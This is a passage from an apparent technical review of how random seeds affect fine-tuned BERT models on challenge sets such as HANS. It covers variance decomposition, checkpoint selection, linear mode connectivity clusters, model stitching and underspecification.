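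Researchers often keep the checkpoint that does best on standard development data. This helps on a challenge set only if the two accuracies rise and fall together. To test this, Zhou and colleagues ranked the checkpoints of each run by their accuracy on two test sets, computed the correlation between the two rankings, and averaged it over the ten seeds:

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{ij}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{Spearman}\left[(a^{i}_{t,s})_{t=1}^{T},\,(a^{j}_{t,s})_{t=1}^{T}\right]$$

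In this formula, $a^{i}_{t,s}$ is the accuracy of checkpoint *t* from seed *s* on test set *i*. The correlation exceeded 0.95 among the two MultiNLI sets and SNLI but was much lower between these and the challenge sets, especially those for word overlap and numerical reasoning. A checkpoint's MultiNLI score is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on the challenge sets.

Variation between checkpoints and variation between seeds are also correlated in newer models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) pretrained ten one-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their initial weights, and ten more that differed only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across a model's last checkpoints also varied more across seeds, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. A researcher can therefore roughly estimate a benchmark's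 seed noise from a single run. Averaging scores over late checkpoints also made comparisons between small models better predictors of how large models would compare. These benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics and code. On a test of shortcuts, averaging would reduce the variation within a run but would not remove a lasting difference between two runs that had learned different rules.

### Splitting the variance in two

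Zhou and colleagues explain the unstable sets by splitting the variance of accuracy into two parts. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run gets item *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The run's accuracy on *N* items is the average of these values:

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i$$

The variance of a sum equals the sum of the covariances of all pairs of terms, including each term paired with itself. The covariance of a term with itself is its variance, and every other pair appears twice, once in each order. This gives

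$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc})=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}(C_i)+\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i,C_j)$$

The first part is single-item variance, which comes from items that some runs get right and others get wrong. The second is inter-example covariance, which is positive when runs that get one item right also tend to get others right, and negative when they tend to get others wrong.

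If a fraction *p* of runs get an item right, that item's variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. The first part, which comes from single items, can therefore contribute a standard deviation of at most $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.29 points on HANS and 0.57 on the numerical test. BERT-base's standard deviations are 1.51 and 3.76 points, so most of the variance must come from covariance.

A made-up test shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose it has 1,000 items and each run has a 50% chance of getting any one of them right. Each item then has a variance of 0.25. If the correlation between every two items is ρ, the formula becomes

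$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc})=\frac{0.25}{N}\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]$$

- With independent answers, ρ is 0, the variance is 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025, and the standard deviation is 1.6 points.
- With a correlation of 0.1, the expression in brackets is 100.9. The variance is about 0.025 and the standard deviation about 16 points.

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice between any two items, but it makes the score's standard deviation ten times what it would be if the items were independent, so the 1,000 items are only as informative about a run as ten independent ones. Writing more items of the same kind does not help, because the standard deviation would still be about 16 points with 10,000 of them.

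These are the published figures for BERT-base. They are square roots, in percentage points, so it is their squares that add up.

| Test set | Total | Single-item part | Covariance part | Single-item share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 56% |
| SNLI-hard | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Antonymy | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 40% |
| Word overlap | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 4% |
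| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.4% |
| Numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 | 0.8% |

For HANS, the total variance is 1.51² = 2.28 and the single-item part is 0.10² = 0.01, which leaves 2.27 for covariance. For the numerical test, the same subtraction gives 14.14 − 0.11 = 14.03. For SNLI, the single-item part (0.13) is larger than the total (0.11), so the covariance must be slightly negative.

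The figures also show how often individual answers change between runs. Multiplying the single-item variance by the number of items gives the average variance per item, and twice that is the chance that two runs differ on whether they get an item right. This chance is about 6% for both HANS and MultiNLI, and about 17% for the numerical test. On average, then, HANS items are about as stable as MultiNLI items. Accuracy varies more on HANS because many of the changes go in the same direction, whereas on MultiNLI they mostly cancel.

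The average correlations behind this are small. Dividing the average covariance by the average variance per item gives about 0.008 for HANS, 0.017 for the numerical test and 0.0001 for MultiNLI. HANS has 450 million pairs of items, so even a correlation of 0.008 is enough for covariance to make up most of the variance in the score.

Related items cause a similar problem in today's evaluations of language models, where several questions may concern the same passage or translate the same question into different languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a group of questions as one observation if their scores are perfectly correlated and as separate observations if they are uncorrelated. If scores within each HANS template were perfectly correlated, the 30,000 examples would count as 30 observations. However, clustered standard errors describe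 the uncertainty from the choice of questions, whereas Zhou and colleagues measure differences between trained models.

### Overall scores hide the spread on HANS

The two founding studies measured the instability of HANS on different sets of examples, so their figures do not necessarily conflict. McCoy and colleagues found a standard deviation of 12 points on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset, while Zhou and colleagues found 1.51 for the same model on HANS as a whole.

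Since the subset makes up one sixth of HANS, a deviation of 12 points there changes the overall score by only 2 points. The other five groups add little variation. If all six groups varied independently by the amounts seen in the 100 runs, the overall standard deviation would be 2.1 points. The ten runs gave a somewhat lower value of 1.51, but with so few runs, that is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.8. Zhou and colleagues also added SNLI to the training data, which may have changed the spread.

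The choice of score also affects which test looks least stable. If the most variable part of HANS counted as a separate test set, with 5,000 items and a standard deviation of 12 points, its size-adjusted deviation would be about 36, using the MultiNLI figure for BERT-base from the ten-seed study. That is higher than any value Zhou and colleagues report. The numerical test looked least stable partly because its items behave alike and the researchers scored it as one block, while they averaged this part of HANS with five steadier ones.

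The overall score also hides differences in how readily runs answer "entailment", because gains on one half of HANS offset losses on the other.

### Choosing checkpoints on challenge items

If scores differ across seeds mainly because training stops at a lucky or unlucky moment, choosing a better checkpoint for each run should bring them closer together. Zhou and colleagues tested this with BERT-base under favorable conditions, drawing the selection and test items from the same challenge set. They used a random 80% of each set to choose each run's best checkpoint and tested that checkpoint on the remaining 20%. For comparison, they also chose checkpoints by MultiNLI accuracy and tested them on the same 20%.

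| Test set | Mean, chosen on MultiNLI | Mean, chosen on challenge items | SD, chosen on MultiNLI | SD, chosen on challenge items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6% | 64.3% | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning | 41.1% | 48.2% | 3.49 | 2.64 |
| Synthetic EQUATE | 41.3% | 47.6% | 3.19 | 1.86 |
| Word overlap | 59.9% | 66.0% | 0.88 | 2.70 |
| Antonymy | 62.9% | 67.2% | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| SICK | 57.3% | 59.3% | 0.55 | 1.26 |
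| SNLI-hard | 80.9% | 81.0% | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Several means rose, which shows that runs often pass through better checkpoints than the one that would be chosen using MultiNLI. The standard deviation fell on five of the twelve challenge sets and rose on seven, tripling on word overlap. The only noticeable falls were on the two overlapping sets of number items, and with ten runs these could be chance.

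On HANS, the runs still differed as much as before, so an unlucky stopping point cannot explain most of the difference. Zhou and colleagues infer that different seeds produce models with lasting differences, and doubt that a simple change to the data or the model would remove them. They also advise against treating the higher means as benchmark results, because models easily overfit challenge sets.

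### Test-set luck and real differences between runs

A run may score well because it produced a better model or because that model happens to suit the items in the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated these possibilities. Test-set variance is the variance of accuracy across runs on a fixed set of items. Distribution-wise variance is the variance of the accuracy each run would have on an unlimited supply of items from the same source. On average, test-set variance is at least as large as distribution-wise variance, because it also includes luck with the items.

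Jordan proved that the distribution-wise variance can be estimated without bias from a single test set of *n* items:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc})-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(C_i)\right)$$

The expression in parentheses is Zhou and colleagues' covariance part, and for thousands of items the factor in front is almost exactly 1. Their covariance column therefore also estimates how much the runs really differ. For BERT-base, the estimate is about 0.2 points on MultiNLI, 1.5 on HANS and 3.7 on the numerical test. A run that does well on HANS should also do well on new sentences from the same thirty templates. The theorem doesn't extend to sentences from other templates, because it covers only items from the same source.

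Jordan's main experiments used image classifiers. Across 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. Independent errors would produce 0.145 points, so nearly all of the variation was due to chance. The distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.033 points. When Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other.

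Training for 4 passes through the data instead of 64 gave a much higher distribution-wise standard deviation, 0.52 points, so the briefly trained networks really did differ in quality. This is relevant to the standard recipe for fine-tuning BERT, which uses three passes, although fine-tuning a pretrained model differs from training a small image network from scratch.

Jordan also fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, a small dataset for recognizing paraphrases:

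| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated distribution-wise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Keeping the run with the best development score, as Devlin and colleagues did, therefore makes sense for BERT-large on this task but barely helps for BERT-base. The BERT-base runs in the top 15% on the development data scored only 0.09 points above average on the test data.

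The results changed when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on five sets:

| Test set | Relation to the training images | Distribution-wise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Same source | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New collection meant to match the original | 0.071 |
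| ObjectNet | Shifted | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Shifted | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted | 0.257 |

As with BERT on MultiNLI and HANS, runs that perform almost the same on familiar data differ on unfamiliar data. Chance variation from the choice of test items cannot explain this, because the estimates exclude it. But the differences are far smaller than on HANS. On ImageNet-Sketch, Jordan expects a group of 50 runs to contain a pair more than one point apart, whereas the best and worst of the 100 BERT runs were 50 points apart on the most variable HANS subset.

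Accuracy on one shifted test set was also a poor predictor of accuracy on another. The highest R² was 0.14, between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images. Every other pair was below 0.01.

Jordan says the reason for the larger variance under distribution shift is unknown, but points to a theory about simple linear classifiers without pretraining. If test inputs have features that never occur in the training data, the training data doesn't affect the weights for those features, so the model's behavior on those inputs depends more on its starting weights. McCoy and colleagues give a similar account of BERT, in which MultiNLI contains too little evidence to choose between a shortcut and a better rule.

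Which random choice differs between runs may matter little. In long CIFAR-10 training, varying only the starting weights produced as much variance as varying the starting weights, data order and image augmentation together. Two networks that started out identical, except that one weight was multiplied by 1.001, disagreed on 5.14% of test images after training, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. If fine-tuning is similarly sensitive, researchers cannot remove the variation between runs by controlling a single random choice.

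Retraining a model and scoring it on the same test set each time does not measure how much its score would vary with a different set of equally good questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation data noise. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 questions right and another gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. Every rerun shows the same two-point lead, but each model's number of correct answers would vary with a standard deviation of about 5 across different samples of questions, so the lead is weak evidence that the second model is better. Wang criticizes recent evaluations that report only the variation between runs or seeds. In comparisons of current language models on the same questions, though, Wang usually found more noise from the models' varying answers than from the choice of questions.

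### Repetitive items or a learned rule

Zhou and colleagues think answers change together mainly because of the test sets, though covariance alone does not establish the cause. Programs generate the unstable sets from a few patterns, so many items look alike, and a model that changes its answer to one will probably change its answer to the rest. They recommend sets with more varied wording and grammar, and ask authors to report the two parts of the variance separately.

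Two of their results support this reading. When they plotted the correlations between HANS items over the course of training, the strong ones formed blocks that matched the templates. EQUATE also shows that involving quantities is not enough to make scores unstable. Both halves of it involve quantities, but for the BERT-like models the size-adjusted deviation was between 1.0 and 2.3 on the natural half and at least 13 on the synthetic half.

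Their example of a highly correlated pair is less convincing, because some of the hundreds of millions of pairs will be this highly correlated by chance. One item has the premise "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited", which entails that the author encouraged the lawyer. In the other, a lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager, which does not entail that they did. The covariance is 0.278, the highest possible with ten runs, which means that the same five runs got both items right.

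The other interpretation is that answers change together because a run applies one rule to all of them. Repeating a pattern does not make accuracy vary across runs unless the runs also treat that pattern differently. The HANS passives, for example, all come from one template, but all 100 runs failed on them.

The HANS lexical-overlap subcases whose accuracy varied across the 100 runs use different constructions, such as relative clauses and joined nouns, but their accuracies rose and fell together. Similar wording does not explain this well. The models' weights fall into separate groups, which also suggests that runs learn different rules.

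The numerical test probably involves both causes. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, showed that three simple rules are enough to get more than 80% of it right. By their count, 35% of the items contain "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those are neutral. Naik and colleagues' construction rules suggest that the phrase is actually in the premise of the neutral items, but it predicts the label either way. After training on just 100 numerical items, ESIM did as well on this test as it originally had on MultiNLI, though its MultiNLI accuracy dropped substantially. Liu and colleagues doubt that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples. If a run's response to one phrase can decide thousands of answers, a small difference between runs, even one unrelated to arithmetic, can move the score by many points.

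A later challenge set appears to confirm that variety brings stability. Saha, Nie and Bansal (2020) built *CONJNLI* from Wikipedia sentences containing "and", "or", "but" or "nor" by removing, adding or replacing one of the joined parts. Two experts labelled the resulting pairs. For example, "He is a Worcester resident and a member of the Democratic Party" entails that he is a member of the party, but a running time of "9 minutes and 9 seconds" contradicts one of 9 minutes.

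Saha and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI with ten seeds and tested it on the 623 development items. Accuracy averaged 64.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.59 points. The single-item part of that deviation was 0.49. They report a covariance part of 0.22, although the other two figures imply about 0.33. Either value is small, which they attribute to the diversity of their items.

Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. They replaced "and" with "either-or" in 100 items, which also changes the correct label. If someone received one degree in 1967 and another in 1973, it follows that he received one in 1967, but this does not follow if he received either one or the other. RoBERTa's predicted label did not change on any of the 100 items. The researchers attribute this to the lexical-overlap heuristic.

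The ten runs may therefore agree because they all follow the same shortcut, as BERT does on passives. Variety could also steady the overall score if runs differ on each type of conjunction but the differences average out, in which case the models would be no more consistent. Separate scores for "and", "or" and "but" from each of the ten runs would help distinguish these explanations, but Saha and colleagues give the variance only for the development set as a whole.

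## Two groups of fine-tuned models separated in weight space

Accuracy alone cannot show whether runs that differ on HANS have learned different rules. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2023), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues examined the weights of the 100 models that McCoy and colleagues had released. Using only the loss on ordinary MultiNLI items, they sorted the runs into clusters of 88 and 12. On the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset of HANS, the larger cluster averages 30.1% accuracy and the smaller averages 9.6%.

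### Loss on the line between two models

A model's weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Mixing two models weight by weight gives the points on the straight line between them:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At α = 1 the result is model A, at α = 0 it is model B, and at α = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. The mixture needs no further training, so researchers can test it like any other model. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss does not rise along the straight line between their weights. Models connected in this way share a basin.

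Earlier work on image classifiers had led researchers to expect that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights would share a basin. Juneja and colleagues first tested this on the five runs with the highest accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset and the five with the lowest. Runs within each group were well connected. On lines between runs from different groups, the MultiNLI loss rose in the middle and accuracy fell.

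Along the path in weight space between two low-scoring models, the loss on the HANS items fell well below that of either model. Their basin therefore contains models that handle these items better than the ones training produced, although lower loss did not always mean higher accuracy.

### Barrier height and the convexity gap

Barrier height measures how far the loss on the line rises above a straight-line blend of the losses at its two ends:

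$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{\alpha}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha)-\big(\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)\right]$$

This can miss a ridge if the two models themselves have a fairly high loss. Juneja and colleagues therefore introduced the convexity gap, the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{\beta,\gamma}\ \mathrm{BH}(\theta_\beta,\theta_\gamma), \qquad 0 \le \beta,\gamma \le 1$$

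Three invented pairs of models show the difference. The middle columns give the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line.

| Pair | Model A | ¼ of the way | Halfway | ¾ of the way | Model B | Barrier height | Convexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.08 |

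In the third pair, each model sits on the outer slope of its own valley. The loss on the ridge between the valleys is lower than at either model, so the barrier height is zero. But the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.48 between the two valley floors, and the convexity gap measures this rise.

The paper also gives a stricter definition of a basin, in which the loss of any mixture of any number of models exceeds the weighted average of their losses by at most a small amount ε. Every pair in such a basin has a convexity gap of at most ε. The reverse does not hold, because three models can be connected pairwise while the loss still rises in the middle of the triangle they form. Juneja and colleagues saw small rises of this kind even among runs in the same group.

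### Clustering the runs without HANS

Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap for all 4,950 pairs of the 100 runs. For each pair, they measured the loss at steps of one tenth along the line between the two models' weights, using a random sample of 512 items from the matched development set. Spectral clustering then converted the gaps into coordinates, placing runs with small gaps between them close together, and divided the runs into two clusters without using HANS results. Gaps measured on the training data were also strongly related to HANS accuracy, so the method does not need held-out examples.

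The researchers measured how firmly a run belongs to its cluster by taking the difference between its distances to the two cluster centers. With a sample of 256 items, the correlation between this difference and accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset had a magnitude of 0.65, which accounts for about 42% of the variance in accuracy. The correlation was stronger with 512 items. When they clustered by barrier height instead, it was only 0.49, or 24% of the variance.

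They also tested an older idea, that models in wide, flat minima generalize better than models in sharp ones. Sharpness is the largest relative increase in loss that tiny changes to the weights can cause. They let each weight change by about one part in 100,000 and used 8,192 updates to search for the combination of changes that raised the loss most. The clusters predicted HANS accuracy much better than sharpness did.

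The difference between the two clusters accounts for about 29% of the variance in accuracy across all 100 runs, less than the large gap between their averages suggests. This estimate is calculated from the two averages and the standard deviations within each cluster, which are 11.0 points for the larger and 3.3 for the smaller. Most of the remaining variance is within the larger cluster, where accuracy varies almost as much as it does across all the runs.

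### Different errors in the two clusters

The paper calls the better runs, which form the larger cluster, "generalizing" models, but their average accuracy is still well below chance. They also make errors of their own, since runs that do well on the non-entailed *constituent* items tend to belong to the smaller cluster, which does worse on lexical overlap.

Juneja and colleagues conclude that the models in the larger cluster are sensitive to syntax, while those in the smaller one treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The constituent heuristic leads a model to judge that "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" entails "The senators ran." A model must recognize a clause before it can apply this heuristic.

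A model that only compares words might get this item right, even though every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, by associating "unless" with the "non-entailment" label without identifying which clause the word governs. In that case, its higher score on constituent items would not reflect better use of grammar. Consistent with this, runs that did well on the non-entailed constituent items tended to have lower accuracy on MultiNLI.

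The researchers considered whether the clusters differ in their use of word position instead of syntax. If so, accuracy on the subsequence items, which depend on unbroken strings of words, should separate the clusters clearly. It separated them less well than accuracy on the items for either of the other two heuristics.

### Paraphrases and early detection

To see whether other tasks produce the same pattern, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions labelled as duplicates or not. They tested the models on PAWS-QQP, where reordering the words can change the meaning, as in "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?" The models again formed two clusters. The larger cluster did better on PAWS-QQP, but its average F1, a score that reflects both missed duplicates and false alarms, was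 only 1.2 points higher. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of the 48 models was separated from the others. It scored highest on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but one model is not enough to establish a pattern.

During training on QQP, some runs in the weaker cluster started near its boundary and drifted toward the stronger one, while runs near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center. The researchers conclude that more training would not have moved the weaker cluster's central runs into the stronger one, and that it may be possible to tell early which rule a run will end up with. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that image classifier runs also settle early into a region whose members are linearly connected.

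This is a promising basis for early detection, but Juneja and colleagues did not build or test a detector. They followed the runs only on QQP, where the clusters hardly differ on the challenge set. Their results therefore do not show whether a BERT run in the smaller MultiNLI cluster would stay there during longer training, which Tu and colleagues found raises HANS accuracy.

A detector would also need other runs for comparison. Measuring all pairs among 100 runs took 114 GPU-hours, compared with about 500 to train the 100 QQP models. Comparing one new run with a few reference runs would take much less compute, but running the challenge set is simpler when the shortcut is known. The method would be most useful for shortcuts that no challenge set covers, though researchers would still have to find out what distinguishes the clusters.

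### Where the groups diverge inside the network

A model's position in weight space does not show which of its layers matter. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used model stitching to look for the difference in the layers. They took the ten best and ten worst of the same 100 runs on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset, joined the lower layers of one run to the upper layers of another, and measured the combined model's accuracy on MultiNLI. They added no trained layer at the join, so the upper layers received the other run's output unchanged.

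Joining any two runs in the lower layers barely reduced accuracy. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the model supplying the lower layers, joining a good run to a bad one reduced accuracy significantly, while joining two runs from the same group still barely reduced it. BERT-base has 12 layers, so the groups diverge in roughly the last three. A statistical comparison of the layers' outputs supported the same conclusion. Like the clustering, both tests used only MultiNLI items. But Brown and colleagues chose the groups by their HANS scores and left out the 80 runs in between, so the experiment does not show that stitching could identify the groups without that selection.

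In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025), image models with very different biases could be stitched together successfully, and so could models trained on unrelated tasks. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes this to stitching not detecting which cues a model ignores. Stitching usually involves training a connecting layer that can translate between the models. Brown and colleagues used no such layer, so the failures they found between groups remain informative. The successes in the lower layers are weaker evidence that all runs learned the same features there, partly because all 100 runs began with identical layers and fine-tuning may have changed the lower ones very little.

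Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, give a different account of how a rule forms. They removed half the components of one BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, and did this with 12 random seeds. The reduced models' accuracy on MultiNLI stayed within about 3 points of the full model's, but their accuracy on one conditional-clause subcase of HANS ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. All of them kept the same nine attention heads, the units that let BERT relate words to one another. Four of these heads connect words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis.

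Disabling one of these heads, in the fourth layer, cut accuracy on HANS's subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 45.4%, and disabling three heads cut it to 3.6%. Accuracy should have risen if the heads only served the shortcut. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a model first learns to detect overlap and later adds components that use this information in a more refined way. On this view, runs start the same way and differ in how much they add, rather than in which of two complete rules they learn. That would fit the wide spread within the larger cluster and the late divergence that Brown and colleagues found.

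### In-distribution accuracy also separates the clusters

The smaller clusters also do worse on familiar data, so they may simply contain worse models. The last two columns show how far each smaller cluster's published average is from the larger cluster's, in standard deviations of the larger cluster.

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Distance to the smaller cluster's average | Distance to the smaller cluster's best run |
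|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| QQP, F1 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 43.6 | 42.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Juneja and colleagues argue that the MultiNLI clusters correspond more closely to behavior on HANS than to general quality. They rely on the last column, where even the best of the 12 runs falls further below the larger cluster's average on HANS than on MultiNLI. The distance between the averages supports the opposite conclusion. On QQP, ordinary accuracy separates the clusters much better than PAWS-QQP accuracy does by both measures, and the researchers accept that word order may not be the right description of the difference there.

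They also note that they measured accuracy and convexity gaps on the same development items, which could exaggerate the link between the two. Their better argument is that the 12 runs do better on constituent items, one of the hard HANS groups, which they should not do if they were merely worse models.

Half a percentage point on MultiNLI is about 49 items, far too small a difference for a researcher with only one run to recognize as a warning. Across these 100 models, though, the development scores give some information about the HANS scores.

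### Whether the basin causes the rule

Entering a particular basin might cause a run to follow the overlap shortcut, or learning a different rule might create the barrier. Slow progress in training could also produce both the shortcut and the barrier. Clustering the runs by the Euclidean distance between their weights also predicts HANS accuracy well, and Juneja and colleagues suggest that basins may matter only because they keep models far apart.

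In their most directly relevant experiment, they modified the training recipe by training the new classifier layer alone before fine-tuning all of BERT. All runs therefore began the second stage with nearly the same weights. The convexity gaps shrank and the clear clusters disappeared, apart from a slight outlier, but the distribution of accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset shifted only slightly. If separate basins were the main cause of the spread, removing them should have had a larger effect.

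The researchers easily found curved paths connecting the two groups' basins, along which the MultiNLI loss stayed almost constant, and models on these paths did poorly on HANS. The paths suggest connected valleys in which models with different rules fit the data equally well, rather than the many separate minima that McCoy and colleagues had pictured.

Image classifiers allow a more controlled test, because researchers can use the training data to determine which rule a model learns. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to photographs, whose position indicated the label. Only the networks trained with the box relied on it. Straight lines in weight space between the two kinds of network crossed a barrier, though curved paths avoided it.

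Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models have no linear connection, even after accounting for symmetries such as reordered neurons, they must use different mechanisms. They do not claim that connected models always use the same mechanism. This distinction matters for the Alignment Forum post *speculative inferences about path dependence in llm*, which proposes treating training as roughly independent of its path if it always yields linearly connected models. The larger BERT cluster gives reason to doubt that inference, since its members are mostly well connected but still differ widely on HANS.

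The same team then tried to change a network's rule by forcing it out of its basin. They fine-tuned networks on 2,500 images without boxes and added two terms to the loss. One rewarded a barrier between the old and new weights, and the other made the network represent images with and without boxes similarly. When 60% of the original training images had contained a box, ordinary fine-tuning left the network with 23.6% accuracy on images with randomly placed boxes, while the new method reached 73.4%. Both terms contributed to the improvement.

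Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, intervened on models' internal representations instead of their position in weight space. They trained small language models on statements about the locations of cities, then fine-tuned them on a new geometric task. Some models solved it only for the kinds of city combinations they had seen in fine-tuning. Two such models were about 7% accurate on new combinations. Training them to reproduce a successful model's internal representation raised this to 28% and 27%, but training them to reproduce its outputs did not help.

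These models differed in their pretraining, so the experiment does not explain the 100 BERT runs. A similar experiment would test the basin account more directly by transferring the upper-layer representation of a good BERT run to a bad one and measuring HANS accuracy. Yang and Park repeated the transfer in Pythia language models with up to 410 million weights. It worked only from the deep layers, which is also where the BERT groups diverge.

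### Results on other models

Juneja and colleagues found barriers of similar size between fine-tuned RoBERTa runs but no clear clusters, and RoBERTa did much better than BERT on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset. They suggest that BERT's clusters may be a sign of too little pretraining.

Later measurements complicate that idea. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pairs of models that were identical except for a small change to one model's weights. They started from BERT checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two inference tasks, QNLI and RTE, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint led to the largest barriers. More pretraining also sometimes made fine-tuning less stable for OLMo, a newer generative model, on mathematics problems.

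These results confirm that fine-tuned language models can end up in separate basins, but Kwok and colleagues did not test whether the basins correspond to different rules. They also found little or no correlation between the distance between two fine-tuned language models and the size of the barrier between them. Distance was related to the convexity gap in the 100 BERT runs, but it may not be a useful substitute for the gap in other models.

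Some barriers may partly reflect how researchers compare weights. Two networks can have different weights and compute the same function, for example if their neurons are in a different order. Juneja and colleagues looked for reordered neurons within BERT's attention heads and found none. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes other symmetries in networks of BERT's type and shows that accounting for them can shrink or remove barriers. These symmetries matter more for models trained from different starting weights than for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. They also cannot explain why the BERT clusters score differently on HANS.

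The question matters for model merging, which averages the weights of fine-tuned models and works poorly if the average lies on a barrier. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) still states that any two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are linearly connected. Its proof assumes that the two models share a roughly convex basin, and the 100 BERT runs are a counterexample. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) treats linear connections as more likely in large pretrained models but not guaranteed.

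## Repeating the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning

McCoy and colleagues compared 100 fine-tuning runs that all started from one pretrained copy of BERT. They conjectured that accuracy would vary more if the pretraining were repeated too. To test this, later teams varied both seeds, pretraining the same model several times and fine-tuning each copy several times. On HANS, the fine-tuning seed seems to account for most of the variation in accuracy, though the estimate is rough. On some other tests, the pretraining seed matters more.

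### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues define a pipeline as the full procedure that produces and validates a model. They call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many distinct models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Such models can behave very differently outside that domain, and the team found examples well beyond NLI, in computer vision, medical imaging, genomics and the prediction of clinical risk from health records.

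They distinguish this from a structural mismatch between the training data and the data a model is used on. Models that fit mismatched training data well tend to fail in the same way whatever their seed, because they have learned a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. When a pipeline is underspecified, the training data don't determine which pattern a model learns, so it depends on an arbitrary detail such as the seed.

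The standard recipe for fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI is underspecified in this sense, because equally good runs differ widely on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset. The passives are an exception, since every run failed on them.

### Five pretrainings with twenty fine-tunings each

For their NLI experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times with different seeds. They fine-tuned each of the five checkpoints on MultiNLI 20 times and tested all 100 runs on HANS and the stress tests. If the pretraining seed matters, runs from the same checkpoint should resemble each other more than runs from different checkpoints do.

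The team measured this with an F statistic, which compares the variance between checkpoints with the variance within them. With *k* runs per checkpoint,

$$F=\frac{k\,s^2_{\text{between}}}{s^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where the numerator uses the variance of the checkpoints' average scores. (The paper's caption gives the ratio upside down.) If all checkpoints were equally good, their averages would still differ a little because of the fine-tuning seeds, and F would be close to 1.

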